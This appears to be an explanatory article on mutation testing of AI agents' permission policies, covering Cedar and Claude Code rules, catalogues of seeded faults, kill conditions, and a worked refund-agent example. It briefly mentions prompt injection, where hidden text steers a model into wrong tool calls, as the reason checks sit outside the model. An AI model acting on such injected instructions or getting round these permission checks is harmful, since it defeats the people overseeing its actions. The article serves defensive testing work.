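# Mutation testing of permission policies for AI agents

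## What is an agent's permission policy, and what does mutation testing measure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are ordinary programs that read files, run shell commands, send email or issue refunds. The model chooses which tool to use and what to pass to it, so the people who deploy agents write rules about which of those choices may take effect. These rules, together with a default answer for calls that no rule covers, make up the agent's permission policy. Software engineers have used mutation testing since the late 1970s to judge a set of tests. The engineer plants a small error in the program, runs the tests again and checks whether any of them now gives a different result. On a permission policy, the same procedure shows whether the tests would detect a slightly wrong rule.

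### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The model emits structured output, often in JSON, that names a tool and its arguments. An interpreter, a regular deterministic program, reads this output and calls the tool. It then appends the tool's response to the model's input and runs the model again. This may repeat several times before the model produces a final reply for the user.

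Every action thus passes through ordinary code before it takes effect, and a permission check belongs there. The check has two parts, an enforcement point and a policy engine. The enforcement point intercepts the tool call and sends the policy engine a request that specifies who is acting, with which tool, on what, and with which arguments. The policy engine checks the request against the policy and returns permit or deny, and the enforcement point then forwards or refuses the call. In AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, the enforcement point is a gateway in front of the tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service intercepts all agent traffic through that gateway and evaluates each request before the agent can reach the tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines both parts in the program that runs the model. According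 to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the program enforces the rules, not the model, and a prompt can affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

The separation matters because the model is unreliable. Adam and colleagues point out that a model may pass wrong arguments out of confusion, or because of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A check outside the model gives the same answer regardless of why the model made the call. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a policy checker built on the proof language Lean, states that the agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies if the checker's observations match the real environment and every consequential tool call passes through the checker. But this guarantee is relative to the specification that people reviewed, so the checker will also reliably enforce any mistaken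 rules in it.

### What the rules look like

Claude Code keeps its permission rules in a settings file, in three lists named allow, ask and deny. Each rule names a tool and, in parentheses, a pattern to match against the tool's input. For instance, the entry `Bash(git push *)` in the deny list stops Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, from running commands that begin with "git push". Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule gets no priority, so a broad deny rule blocks a command even when a narrower allow rule matches it.

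When a call matches no rule, the outcome depends on a separate setting, the permission mode. Anthropic describes the modes for developers who build their own agents on the same software. In the default mode, a call that needs approval goes to a function that the developer supplies. In a mode for unattended use, the program denies such a call. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the program approves nearly everything that no deny or ask rule has caught. The same rules can therefore produce quite different permission policies, and anyone who tests only the rules leaves out what happens to calls that match none of them.

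AgentCore takes its rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. The tutorial in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up a tool for customer refunds and limits it with one rule, given here with its long identifiers shortened:

```
permit(principal, action == …process_refund, resource == …)
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };
```

The parentheses contain the rule's scope, which names the principal (whoever makes the request), the action (the tool), and the resource (the gateway). The `when` clause sets a condition on an argument, here that the refund is below $1,000.

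Cedar also has `forbid` rules, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how they interact with permit rules. The engine evaluates every rule that applies. If any forbid rule matches, it denies the request. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and denies it if none do. An exception inside a forbid rule only stops that rule from applying and doesn't grant permission. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a forbid rule with no conditions, which blocks every tool on the gateway regardless of the permit rules.

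For a request $c$, permit rules $p$ and forbid rules $f$, this logic fits in one line:

$$\text{permit}(c) \iff \Big(\bigvee_{p} p(c)\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\Big)$$

A policy allows an action when at least one permit rule holds and no forbid rule does. *LEANGUARD* adds two conditions: every rule of a third type, called a requirement, must hold, and the evaluation must run without error.

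Testing is more complicated when an engine can return a third answer. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a runtime for tool-using agents, defines the decision as a function that returns allow, prompt or deny, and Claude Code's ask rules work the same way. A prompt leaves the decision to a person, so the policy alone no longer determines whether the call goes through. Rules that depend on history also complicate testing. AWS now also accepts policies in Dogwood, a newer language whose conditions can refer to earlier events in the session, such as an approval that must come before a transfer. A test of such a rule has to replay the earlier events before making the final request.

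When several agents work together, a policy may forbid a particular agent from calling a particular tool. That agent and tool form a restricted pair.

### How mutation testing works

*An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces mutation testing to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. It became a field of research later that decade, with work such as *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). Its inventors meant it for computer programs. Martin and Xie (2007) adapted it to policies in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, treating the policy as the program, requests as the test inputs, and the policy engine's responses as the outputs.

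A test of a policy consists of a request and an expected answer. The expected answer comes from an oracle, which may be a written requirement or a person who knows what the rule is for. A denial test is one whose expected answer is deny. The AWS tutorial ends by testing a $500 refund, which should be allowed, and a $2,000 refund, which should be denied. Both tests pass on the rule as written, as mutation testing requires, because the tester must fix any error the tests reveal in the original rule before mutating it.

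Now the seeding begins. A mutation operator is a fixed recipe for introducing one kind of error, such as deleting a rule, and each application of it produces a mutant, a copy of the policy with that single error in it. A test kills the mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. A mutant that no test kills survives. Five mutants of the refund rule, worked out by hand, show how the tutorial's two tests perform:

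| Seeded change | $500 refund | $2,000 refund | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original rule) | permit | deny | – |
| Delete the rule | deny | deny | killed |
| Delete the condition | permit | permit | killed |
| Raise the limit to 1,500 | permit | deny | survives |
| Replace `<` with `<=` | permit | deny | survives |
| Replace `< 1000` with `<= 999` | permit | deny | survives |

Deleting the rule gives a narrowing mutant, which denies something that the original permits. The next three changes give widening mutants, which permit something that the original denies. The last change gives an equivalent mutant, which answers every possible request as the original does. The refund tool accepts only whole-dollar amounts, so "below 1,000" and "at most 999" cover the same amounts.

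There are two common ways to turn such a table into a number. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, subtracts the equivalent mutants before dividing. With $K$ for the killed mutants, $M$ for all mutants and $E$ for the equivalent ones,

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M - E}, \qquad \text{kill ratio} = \frac{K}{M}.$$

The tutorial's two tests have a mutation score of 2/4, or 0.5, and a kill ratio of 2/5, or 0.4. Another denial test, for a refund of exactly $1,000, kills both the mutant with the raised limit and the one with the changed comparison sign. The mutation score rises to 1, but the kill ratio rises only to 0.8, and no further test can raise it because the fifth mutant is equivalent. Martin and Xie report the kill ratio, as do others who cannot identify all their equivalent mutants, so a reader who sees 80 per cent cannot tell from that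 figure alone whether the tests have a gap.

A mutation score measures the adequacy of the tests, so it is only indirect evidence about the program or policy being tested. DeMillo imagined a vendor who gives a program and its tests to an impartial evaluator, who reports to the customer. The customer would most like to know the probability that the program is correct. DeMillo thought this was unattainable and proposed reporting a level of confidence in the adequacy of the tests instead.

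### The two assumptions

Planted errors matter only as stand-ins for the errors people really make. The score applies to those real errors only if two assumptions hold.

One is the competent programmer hypothesis. As Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to correct. If so, real errors are small, and small planted errors can stand in for them. AWS's explanation of Cedar contains an example of such an error in a policy. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 gets no refund. The rule is missing one character, the same change as in the fourth mutant above. One slip on a documentation page is weak evidence for the hypothesis, and the evidence for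 ordinary programs is also inconclusive, according to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021).

The other assumption is the coupling effect: tests that uncover simple errors tend to uncover much more complex ones too. This makes the method practical, because testers can plant simple errors and skip the vast number of complicated ones. Early experiments were encouraging. DeMillo reports on six Cobol programs whose tests already killed every simple mutant that was not equivalent. The experimenters then made 50,000 random pairs of simple mutants for each program. Of these 300,000 double errors, only seven changed a program's behaviour and still escaped the tests. With pairs of related mutants, 23 of 60,000 escaped. Jia and Harman cite later work by Jeff Offutt in which tests written for single errors killed over 99 per cent of double and triple ones. However, all these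 complex errors were combinations of simple ones. A policy author who misunderstands who should have access may make a very different kind of error.

Budd and colleagues also proved a form of the coupling effect for decision tables, which resemble permission policies. Each rule in a decision table requires certain conditions to be true or false, ignores the others, and triggers a set of actions. A mutant changes one rule so that it depends on one condition it had ignored. If tests exercise every rule and kill every such mutant that isn't equivalent to the original table, they also expose every other table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently.

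However, the proof requires each rule to have a distinct set of actions, so that the output identifies which rule fired. A permission policy can only return permit or deny, so the theorem does not apply to a policy with two or more permit rules.

The same paper contains a counterexample with four yes-or-no conditions. Read as a policy, the first table permits a request when conditions 1 and 3 have the same value, and the second when conditions 2 and 4 do. Eight tests kill every mutant of the first table, yet both tables give identical answers on all eight. They disagree on the other eight of the sixteen possible combinations. So tests can get a perfect score on a policy that is wrong for half of all possible requests. The example is contrived, and a competent author is unlikely to write one of these tables while meaning the other. Still, it shows that for policies the coupling effect depends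 on the competent programmer hypothesis and cannot compensate when that hypothesis is false.

### Declared and tested permissions

A line in a settings file declares a permission, but the permission is tested only if at least one test would fail if the line were wrong. A file can be full of careful declarations without a single such test. In Claude Code, for example, rules that restrict where the agent may write files must go under the name of the Edit tool. Anthropic warns that a path rule under the name of the Write tool matches no call and has no effect. A colleague who reads that rule would wrongly think it blocks writes to the path. One test that attempts to write to the forbidden path and expects a denial would reveal the mistake.

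The gap in testing the refund limit is harder to notice, because the limit has tests and they pass. They would also pass if the limit were $1,500 instead of $1,000. A check against the tool's schema wouldn't catch the difference either, because the schema requires only that the amount be a whole number.

There is a further reason to expect such gaps for agents. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, observe that most evaluations of multi-agent systems report whether the agents completed their task, rather than whether the tests can detect a fault such as a silently removed restriction. An agent that has lost a restriction can still do everything it could do before, so it completes the task and the evaluation shows no problem. Mutation testing measures how many such faults the tests catch. It is still unclear whether a high score is good evidence that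 somebody has tested the agent's permissions, and which mistakes a policy could contain despite a perfect score.

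## What errors are seeded into a permission policy?

The refund mutants came from guesses about how someone might get a spending limit wrong. A mutation tool needs such guesses in advance, as a catalogue of operators it can apply to any policy in a given language. Each catalogue is based on a fault model, which is a list of the mistakes its designers expect policy authors to make. A mutation score covers only those mistakes, so even a perfect score means little if the catalogue omits important ones.

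### Typos and mistakes of logic

Martin and Xie wrote their operators for XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), an industry standard for access rules. An XACML policy is a list of rules. Each rule has an effect, either permit or deny, and usually a target, which specifies the users, resources and actions it covers. A condition may narrow the rule further. A policy can also have a target, and so can a policy set, which bundles several policies. Because rules may conflict on a request, every policy also specifies a combining algorithm. Under "first-applicable", the first matching rule determines the result. Under "permit-overrides", any matching permit rule permits the request, and under "deny-overrides", any matching deny rule denies it.

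Martin and Xie's fault model separates typos from mistakes of logic. The typos that matter leave a file that still loads but has the wrong meaning. In their example from Fedora, an open-source system for managing digital content, a policy protects a resource named "demo:5". A schema that lists the valid names will catch the typo "demo5" but accept "demo:6", which is also a real resource. Mistakes of logic involve the constructs of the policy language, such as the order of the rules or the choice of combining algorithm, and no schema detects them.

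Eleven mutation operators seed errors into a policy. Eight imitate typos by making the target of a policy set, policy or rule, or the condition of a rule, either always true or always false. The other three imitate mistakes of logic. One flips a rule's effect, one changes the algorithm that combines rules, and one changes the algorithm that combines policies.

The Fedora policy shows the effects of these errors. It combines two rules using first-applicable. The first denies three named users the dissemination of demo:5, and the second permits every other request for that resource. Making the first rule's condition always true prevents anyone from disseminating the resource, while making it always false lets the three users do so. Flipping the first rule to permit opens the resource to everyone for every purpose, and flipping the second to deny closes it completely. Martin and Xie point out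 that permit-overrides would be a severe mistake here, because the second rule matches every request and would always override the first. Deny-overrides makes no difference as long as the rules evaluate without error, since the deny rule already comes first.

The catalogue produces few mutants. For instance, flipping effects gives one mutant per rule, and changing the rule-combining algorithm gives two for any policy with more than one rule. The total grows in proportion to the number of elements in the policy. Martin and Xie note that for ordinary programs it grows with the number of references to data multiplied by the number of data objects.

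The typo operators, however, imitate real typos only crudely. An author who types "demo:6" instead of "demo:5" removes the rules from one resource and applies them to another. Making the target always false imitates only the removal, and making it always true greatly exaggerates the misapplication. None of the eleven operators swaps one valid name for another, although Martin and Xie say a schema cannot catch that typo.

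Later work on XACML added finer changes. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) uses fourteen operators for XACML 3.0. It keeps eight operators from 2007 and omits those for policy sets because it covers only single policies. Of the six additional operators, two insert or remove a "not" in a condition, two put either the permit rules or the deny rules first, one deletes a rule, and one deletes a single element from a target that lists several.

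The sample policy applies to the departments "HR" or "IT", and one mutant drops "IT", so the policy no longer applies to anyone in that department. Another mutant drops "part-time" from a rule that denies off-campus access to guests and part-time staff, so the rule covers only guests. Both deletions shrank the target because the deleted element was one of two alternatives. Deleting one of several requirements that must all hold would have made the target larger.

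Some of these operators are of little use for the agent systems described earlier. Cedar and Claude Code have a fixed order of precedence, so policy authors cannot choose the wrong combining algorithm, and reordering the rules within a list yields only equivalent mutants. Flipping an effect still applies, and in Claude Code it means putting an entry in the wrong list.

Errors can also be seeded in a policy's default, which decides requests that no rule covers. XACML 3.0 has two combining algorithms, "deny-unless-permit" and "permit-unless-deny", that give opposite answers to such a request. An author who picks the second by mistake allows everything the rules don't mention. The closest mistake in Claude Code is choosing the wrong permission mode, which a tool that mutates only the lists of rules would never reproduce.

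### Wrong roles, missing rules and extra rules

Most of the 2007 operators depend on how XACML expresses a policy. In *A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation*, Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry (2008) looked for operators that would work on any rule-based model. They treat a policy as a set of rules, each with a type, such as permission or prohibition, and a list of parameters, such as a role, an activity and a time. Their five operators use only this structure. One changes a rule's type, one replaces a parameter with another of the same kind, one replaces a parameter with one of its descendants in a hierarchy, one adds a rule, and one removes a rule. The abbreviation RTT means "rule target true" in Martin and Xie's catalogue but a changed rule type in the 2008 paper.

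Mouelhi and colleagues illustrate the operators with a library that has students, secretaries and a director. Secretaries and the director both count as personnel. The policy has five rules:

1. Students may borrow books on working days.
2. Students may not borrow books during holidays.
3. Secretaries may not borrow books.
4. Personnel may modify user accounts on working days.
5. The director may create user accounts on working days.

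Removing rule 1 stops students from borrowing, assuming the system denies whatever no rule permits. Turning rule 4 into a prohibition stops all personnel from modifying accounts. Replacing "personnel" in rule 4 with its descendant "secretary" stops only the director from modifying accounts. A policy author who thinks of account maintenance as secretarial work could easily write this last version by mistake.

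They also wrote a similar policy in a role-based model, in which some rules place people in roles and others give permissions to roles. One rule makes Romain a student. In one mutant, a single changed word makes him a member of personnel instead, so he can no longer borrow books but can now modify other people's accounts.

Mouelhi and colleagues stress that the same operator simulates different mistakes in different models. In the role-based policy, every rule contributes to a permission, so adding a rule can only give someone more access. In the five-rule policy above, an added rule may be a permission or a prohibition. The effect of removing a rule can also vary, depending on the system's default. Rule 3 bars secretaries from borrowing, and no other rule permits them to borrow. Deleting it changes no answer if the system denies requests by default, but lets every secretary borrow if the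 system permits them by default.

Other policies are graphs, in which a permission follows from a path through several links. *Mutation Analysis of NGAC Policies* (Chen, Dubrovenski and Xu, 2021) defines 40 mutation operators for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard for such policies. Five act on assignments, which place users and objects in groups. Seven act on associations, which give a group of users certain rights over a group of objects. Ten act on prohibitions, which override those rights. The remaining 18 act on obligations, which in NGAC are instructions to change the graph when some event occurs.

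In their example, Mia is an attorney at a law firm but not a lead attorney. All attorneys may write to the objects in two case files, but only lead attorneys may add to the first file. One operator adds an assignment. If the new assignment places Mia among the lead attorneys, she gains the right to add to the first case, even though the association that grants this right is unchanged. An error in one part of the graph can thus affect a permission defined in another, and someone who reviews only the associations would miss it.

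The operators for prohibitions change how a rule describes its objects. Suppose that a prohibition stops Mia from writing to objects that belong to the new case and do not belong to the first case. It covers one object, labelled Nick. If an operator changes the "and" to "or", the prohibition also covers an object labelled Alice, which belongs to both cases, so Mia can no longer write to it.

The obligation operators go furthest beyond a fixed list of rules because they alter how the policy responds to events. In the law firm example, an obligation deletes the new case when a lead attorney withdraws from it. Mutants can delete the whole obligation, make it wait for a different user or operation, negate a condition or drop an action from the response. Chen and colleagues report that an invalid change to the assignments or associations shows up as soon as the tool loads the policy, but an invalid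 obligation stays hidden until its triggering event occurs. Agent rules that depend on earlier events, such as Dogwood's, need similar care when mutated.

### Which mutants widen and which narrow

The name of an operator often does not reveal whether it makes a policy looser or stricter. The answers to requests do. Let $P$ be the set of requests that the original policy permits and $P'$ the set that the mutant permits. Then

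$$\text{widening} \iff P' \setminus P \neq \varnothing, \qquad \text{narrowing} \iff P \setminus P' \neq \varnothing.$$

A mutant can satisfy both conditions, as when Romain changes roles. If it satisfies neither, then $P' = P$ and the mutant is equivalent.

In Cedar, deleting a permit rule or making it apply to fewer requests can narrow the policy but never widen it, and doing the same to a forbid rule can widen the policy but never narrow it. Making either kind of rule apply to more requests has the opposite effect. Whether "delete a rule" or "remove a condition" widens or narrows the policy therefore depends on whether the rule is a permit or a forbid. Replacing a role or a resource with an unrelated one usually widens the policy in some places and narrows it in others, since the rule stops applying to some requests and starts applying to others.

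In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which language models translate written policy sentences into NGAC graphs and a separate checker looks for mistakes. To test the checker, they seeded errors into the graphs with twelve operators, which they classified by their consequences. An error is fail-open if it grants access that should not exist, as when an operator adds a spurious grant. It is fail-closed if it blocks legitimate access, as when an operator deletes a grant or turns it into a denial.

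One fail-open operator replaces the target of a grant with the target's parent, imitating a mistake that is easy to make in any hierarchy. In the paper's hospital example, someone who should have access only to a patient's identifier gets access to the whole patient record, including the password and the security question. The resulting rule looks normal because it names a real resource, conflicts with no other rule, and still covers everything the original covered.

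Fail-open and widening errors overlap only partly. One operator adds a grant where a denial already covers the same operation. Habib and colleagues count this as fail-open, but in NGAC a denial overrides a grant, so every request gets the same answer as before while the denial remains. Another operator replaces one permitted operation with a different one. They classify it by what it grants, although it also removes a permission. Their categories help a reviewer see which errors are dangerous, but comparing $P$ and $P'$ is more useful for judging tests, because a test can only detect a change in an answer.

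Their study also shows how much the results depend on where the operators come from. They designed eight of the twelve operators to exercise particular checks in their own checker, which they acknowledge is circular, so they took the other four from mistakes their language models had made. The checker caught 99.7 per cent of the errors from the first eight operators, but only about 9 per cent of the parent replacements. These figures describe a checker of graph structure, not a set of tests, but any mutation score could be skewed in the same way, because people who both write the tests and choose the operators may well overlook the same mistakes in each.

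Few catalogues have such a link to observed errors. Martin and Xie derived theirs from the constructs of XACML, and Chen and colleagues went through the parts of an NGAC policy and asked how each could be wrong. This is a sensible way to cover a language thoroughly, but it does not show which mistakes are common, and a mutation score counts a rare mistake as heavily as a frequent one.

### Agents, tools and handoffs

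Kahani and Bagherzadeh apply their operators to a specification of a multi-agent workflow, which lists the agents, the tools each may use, the restricted pairs, and the handoffs by which one agent can pass a conversation to another. Their four classes of fault cover handoffs, tools, restrictions, and the agents themselves. They say that these classes occur in the code and issue reports of agent frameworks, but they don't report how often.

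Four of the fourteen operators remove, redirect, reverse or add a handoff. Another four withdraw an allowed tool, redirect a permission to a different tool, make a tool return errors, or rename a tool. Three relax, remove or tighten a restriction. The last three delete an agent, swap the instructions of two agents, or clear an agent's instructions. Not all of these are errors in a permission policy. Clearing an agent's instructions, for example, may greatly change its behavior but doesn't change its permissions.

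The running example is a customer-service workflow with a triage agent, an agent that answers common questions, and an agent that books seats. One tool looks up answers and the other changes a seat. The question-answering agent may use only the lookup tool, the booking agent may use only the seat tool, and the triage agent may use neither, so four agent-tool pairs are restricted. The fourteen operators produce 35 mutants of this workflow, of which ten change a restriction and two redirect a tool.

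Relaxing a restriction moves a pair from the forbidden list to the allowed list, so that the question-answering agent, for example, can change seats. This widening mutant reproduces the mistake of a developer who loosens a rule during a policy change without noticing what else that permits. Tightening a restriction does the reverse. If the booking agent loses the seat tool, it can no longer do its job, so the mutant is narrowing. Redirecting a tool both widens and narrows the policy. If the question-answering agent's permission to look up answers becomes a permission to change seats, the agent loses the tool it needs and gains one that the original policy forbade.

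Removing a restriction is harder to classify because the paper describes its effect in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that deleting the restriction on the question-answering agent silently grants it a forbidden booking action. Their definition of the operator says that the tool stays uncallable, because the deletion does not add the agent-tool pair to the allowed list. The results match the definition. None of the 126 removal mutants led to a forbidden call, compared with 116 of the 126 relaxation mutants and 61 of the 157 mutants that redirected a tool.

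This is the same ambiguity as in rule 3 of the library policy. If an agent can call only the tools that some rule allows, deleting a restriction on a tool that was never allowed produces a mutant equivalent to the original as a permission policy. If the agent can call any tool that no rule forbids, the same deletion lets the agent call the tool. Anyone who uses this operator needs to establish the default first, or they may mistake a harmless edit for a dangerous gap in the tests or dismiss a dangerous edit as harmless.

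### How well the catalogues fit an agent's permissions

The table lists six plausible errors in an agent's permissions and the operators in these catalogues that imitate each one. "None" means that no operator does.

| Error | Example | Direction | Nearest operator for conventional policies | Operator for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role changed | The permission to change seats names the question-answering agent instead of the booking agent | Either, often both at once | Replace a parameter (Mouelhi and colleagues) | None |
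| Rule deleted | A rule about refunds disappears | Either: widening for a forbid rule, narrowing for a permit rule | Remove a rule (Mouelhi and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) | Remove a restriction or withdraw an allowed tool (Kahani and Bagherzadeh) |
| Scope widened | Permission to edit one folder becomes permission to edit its parent folder | Widening | Replace a target with its parent (Habib and colleagues) | For whole tools only: relax a restriction (Kahani and Bagherzadeh) |
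| Argument limit loosened | The refund limit rises from $1,000 to $1,500 | Widening | None; removing the whole condition is closest (Martin and Xie) | None |
| Approval step dropped | A transfer goes through without a person's consent | Widening | Make a condition always true (Martin and Xie) | None |
| Delegation added | The question-answering agent can hand a conversation to the booking agent | Widening | Add an assignment (Chen and colleagues) | Add a handoff (Kahani and Bagherzadeh) |

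Three of the six errors have no operator for agents. Kahani and Bagherzadeh apply only one operator at a time, but seeding a changed role would take two of their operators together, one to relax the restriction on the wrong agent and one to tighten the permission of the right one. Swapping two agents' instructions changes what the agents try to do but leaves their permissions as they were, so it does not seed this error.

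The missing operator for argument limits matters more, because an agent's permissions often depend on what it passes to a tool as well as which tool it calls. Removing the whole condition is a poor substitute. The tutorial's two refund tests caught that error but missed the limit of $1,500, so a tester who seeded only the removal would conclude that the limit was well tested. The missing operator would have to change the number slightly or change the comparison sign for every numeric limit in the policy.

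Approval steps fit poorly into mutation catalogues designed for policies that either permit or deny a call. In Claude Code, moving an entry from the ask list to the allow list lets a call run without anyone's approval. This widens the policy if a call awaiting approval counts as not permitted. Deleting the entry has a less predictable effect, because the outcome may then depend on the permission mode. When a rule checks for an earlier approval, the closest precedents are the obligation operators of Chen and colleagues, some of which remove or negate a condition.

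The existing operator is too coarse to change scope. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's restrictions apply to whole tools, so relaxing one can give an agent the file editor but cannot extend its use from one folder to another. *Agenra* (2026), which presents an authorization language for agents, comes closer. It tests whether its analysis detects unsafe revisions of a policy, including two that widen a resource and violate the safety specification. These are individual test cases, but they show that somebody could write an operator that widens scope for agents.

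An added delegation differs from the other widening errors in the table because the question-answering agent gains no tool and each agent keeps its own restrictions. The mutant permits a new handoff, through which a conversation can reach an agent with different tools. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiment, none of the 120 mutants with an added handoff led to a forbidden call. A test that only checks which agent may call which tool cannot detect the added handoff. Adding an assignment in NGAC is only a loose parallel, because there the user acquires the rights of the new group.

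These gaps may not last long. Two recent papers on controlling agents' actions, *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) and *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), cite Martin and Xie's fault model. Operators for agents may also exist outside the catalogues in the table.

Even a complete set of mutation operators for rules would miss errors in the information the rules rely on. In one case in *Agenra*, a tool for batch operations is registered with fewer effects than it has, and the monitor allows a deletion that nobody declared. Every rule in such a policy may be as its author intended. To reproduce this mistake, a mutation tool would have to change the batch tool's description, not the policy.

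## When does a test catch a seeded error?

A test can exercise a faulty rule and still pass, as the AWS tutorial's two refund tests did with the raised limit. Whether a test catches an error depends on the exact request it makes, and a tester can work out which requests will catch a given error.

### Three conditions for a kill

In the 2022 paper with fourteen operators for XACML, Xu and colleagues show that a request kills a mutant if and only if it meets three constraints. The request must make the engine evaluate the changed element (reachability). The changed element must then give a different result from the original (necessity), and that difference must change the policy's final answer (propagation).

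Their sample policy applies to two departments, HR and IT, and has six rules:

1. Permit directors on campus.
2. Permit directors off campus.
3. Permit deputies on campus.
4. Permit deputies off campus.
5. Deny guests and part-time staff off campus.
6. Deny interns and contractors off campus.

The policy combines its rules with permit-overrides, so the engine can stop as soon as a request matches everything in a permit rule. Suppose a mutant flips the effect of rule 3, so that the rule denies deputies on campus.

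To reach rule 3, a request must come from HR or IT, because otherwise the policy doesn't apply at all. It must also avoid rules 1 and 2, since a permit from either would end the evaluation. Necessity requires rule 3 to fire, because a rule that doesn't fire gives the same result whatever its effect. The requester must therefore be a deputy on campus. Propagation requires that no later permit rule fires, because its permit would override the mutant's denial and restore the original answer. Rule 4 is the only later permit rule. Together, the constraints are:

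$$
\underbrace{(\text{HR} \vee \text{IT}) \wedge \neg(\text{director} \wedge \text{on campus}) \wedge \neg(\text{director} \wedge \text{off campus})}_{\text{reachability}}
$$

$$
\wedge\ \underbrace{(\text{deputy} \wedge \text{on campus})}_{\text{necessity}}\ \wedge\ \underbrace{\neg(\text{deputy} \wedge \text{off campus})}_{\text{propagation}}
$$

Each requester has one title and one location, so a deputy on campus satisfies all three negations. The only remaining requirement is that the deputy be from HR or IT. The original policy permits a request from an HR deputy on campus and the mutant denies it, so this request kills the mutant.

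Similar requests don't catch the seeded error. A director on campus gets a permit from rule 1, so the engine never evaluates rule 3. A deputy's request from off campus reaches rule 3, but the rule doesn't fire in either version. No request here fails only at propagation, but some would if rule 4 permitted deputies everywhere, because rule 4 would then always override the flipped rule. The mutant would then be equivalent to the original.

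Necessity is easy to overlook because a tester can see that the tests run the changed code and assume that they check it. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* describes a gate that allows an agent's proposed shell commands, denies them or refers them for review. The gate assigns each file to a zone, such as the agent's working area, by matching the file's path against a list of folders. When several folders match, the original gate uses the longest match, and one mutant uses the shortest. This mutant survived because no test used a path that the two methods assign to different zones. Another mutant changed how the gate resolves the paths that the agent declares in advance. It survived because it differed from the original only on paths that pass through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), and no test declared such a path.

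A test can catch a seeded error only if the error changes something the test compares. In an earlier round of the same study, six mutants changed only the reason the gate returned for a decision. Tests that compared only decisions missed all six, while tests that also compared reasons caught five.

For ordinary programs, propagation is the hardest constraint to solve, because loops and branches create a vast number of paths through the code. Tools that generate tests from mutants therefore mostly solve only for reachability and necessity. XACML policies have no loops, which makes the full problem manageable. In *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020) pass all three constraints to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Each solution becomes a request that the mutant and the original policy answer differently.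 A person must still work out the expected answer from the requirements, because the difference does not show which policy is correct, and occasionally it may be the mutant.

### A support agent with ten mutants

Consider a customer-support agent that may read tickets, issue refunds of up to $50 and send email to customers but to nobody else. It may not issue any refund on an account that the company has flagged. In simplified Cedar, its policy has four rules:

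```
permit(read_ticket);
permit(refund)      when { amount <= 50 };
permit(send_email)  when { recipient is a customer };
forbid(refund)      when { account is flagged };
```

As usual in Cedar, a forbid rule beats any permit rule, and the engine denies whatever no rule covers. Refunds are in whole dollars.

Most testers would start by checking that the agent can do its job. Three tests cover this by trying to read a ticket, refund $30 on an ordinary account, and email a customer, all of which should be permitted. Three denial tests then try a $30 refund on a flagged account, a $51 refund on an ordinary account, and an email to an outsider. The table shows how these six tests perform on ten mutants.

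| Seeded change | Direction | Tests that kill it | Why the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the ticket permit | Narrowing | Read a ticket | No rule permits reading tickets |
| Delete the refund permit | Narrowing | Refund $30 | No rule permits refunds |
| Delete the email permit | Narrowing | Email a customer | No rule permits email |
| Lower the refund limit to $20 | Narrowing | Refund $30 | $30 is above the new limit |
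| Raise the refund limit to $500 | Widening | Refund $51 | $51 is within the new limit |
| Drop the refund limit | Widening | Refund $51 | The rule permits any amount |
| Drop the recipient condition | Widening | Email an outsider | The rule permits any recipient |
| Let the ticket permit cover every tool | Widening | Refund $51; email an outsider | The ticket rule permits both |
| Delete the forbid rule | Widening | Refund $30 on a flagged account | The refund permit applies and nothing overrides it |
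| Turn the forbid rule into a permit | Widening | Refund $30 on a flagged account | Two rules permit the refund and none forbids it |

The three tests that expect a permit kill four of the ten mutants, and all four narrow the policy. The three denial tests kill the other six. None of the ten mutants is equivalent to the original policy, so adding the denial tests raises the mutation score from 0.4 to 1.

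The three constraints become simpler for a policy like this one. Cedar's answer doesn't depend on the order of the rules, so an earlier rule can't keep a request from reaching a later one. Suppose an error changes a permit rule $p_i$ into $p_i'$. A request $c$ kills the mutant exactly when the two versions of the rule disagree on $c$, no other permit rule matches it, and no forbid rule matches it:

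$$p_i(c) \neq p_i'(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{j \neq i} \neg p_j(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)$$

If the error changes a forbid rule $f_i$ into $f_i'$, at least one permit rule must match the request, since otherwise the engine denies it anyway, and no other forbid rule may match:

$$f_i(c) \neq f_i'(c)\ \wedge\ \bigvee_{p} p(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{j \neq i} \neg f_j(c)$$

These formulas show why the denial tests need specific amounts and accounts. The flagged-account test uses a $30 refund because the refund permit covers that amount. If it used $80, the limit would block the refund even after someone deleted the forbid rule, and the deletion would go undetected. The $51 test needs an ordinary account because on a flagged one, the forbid rule would block the refund even if the limit were wrong.

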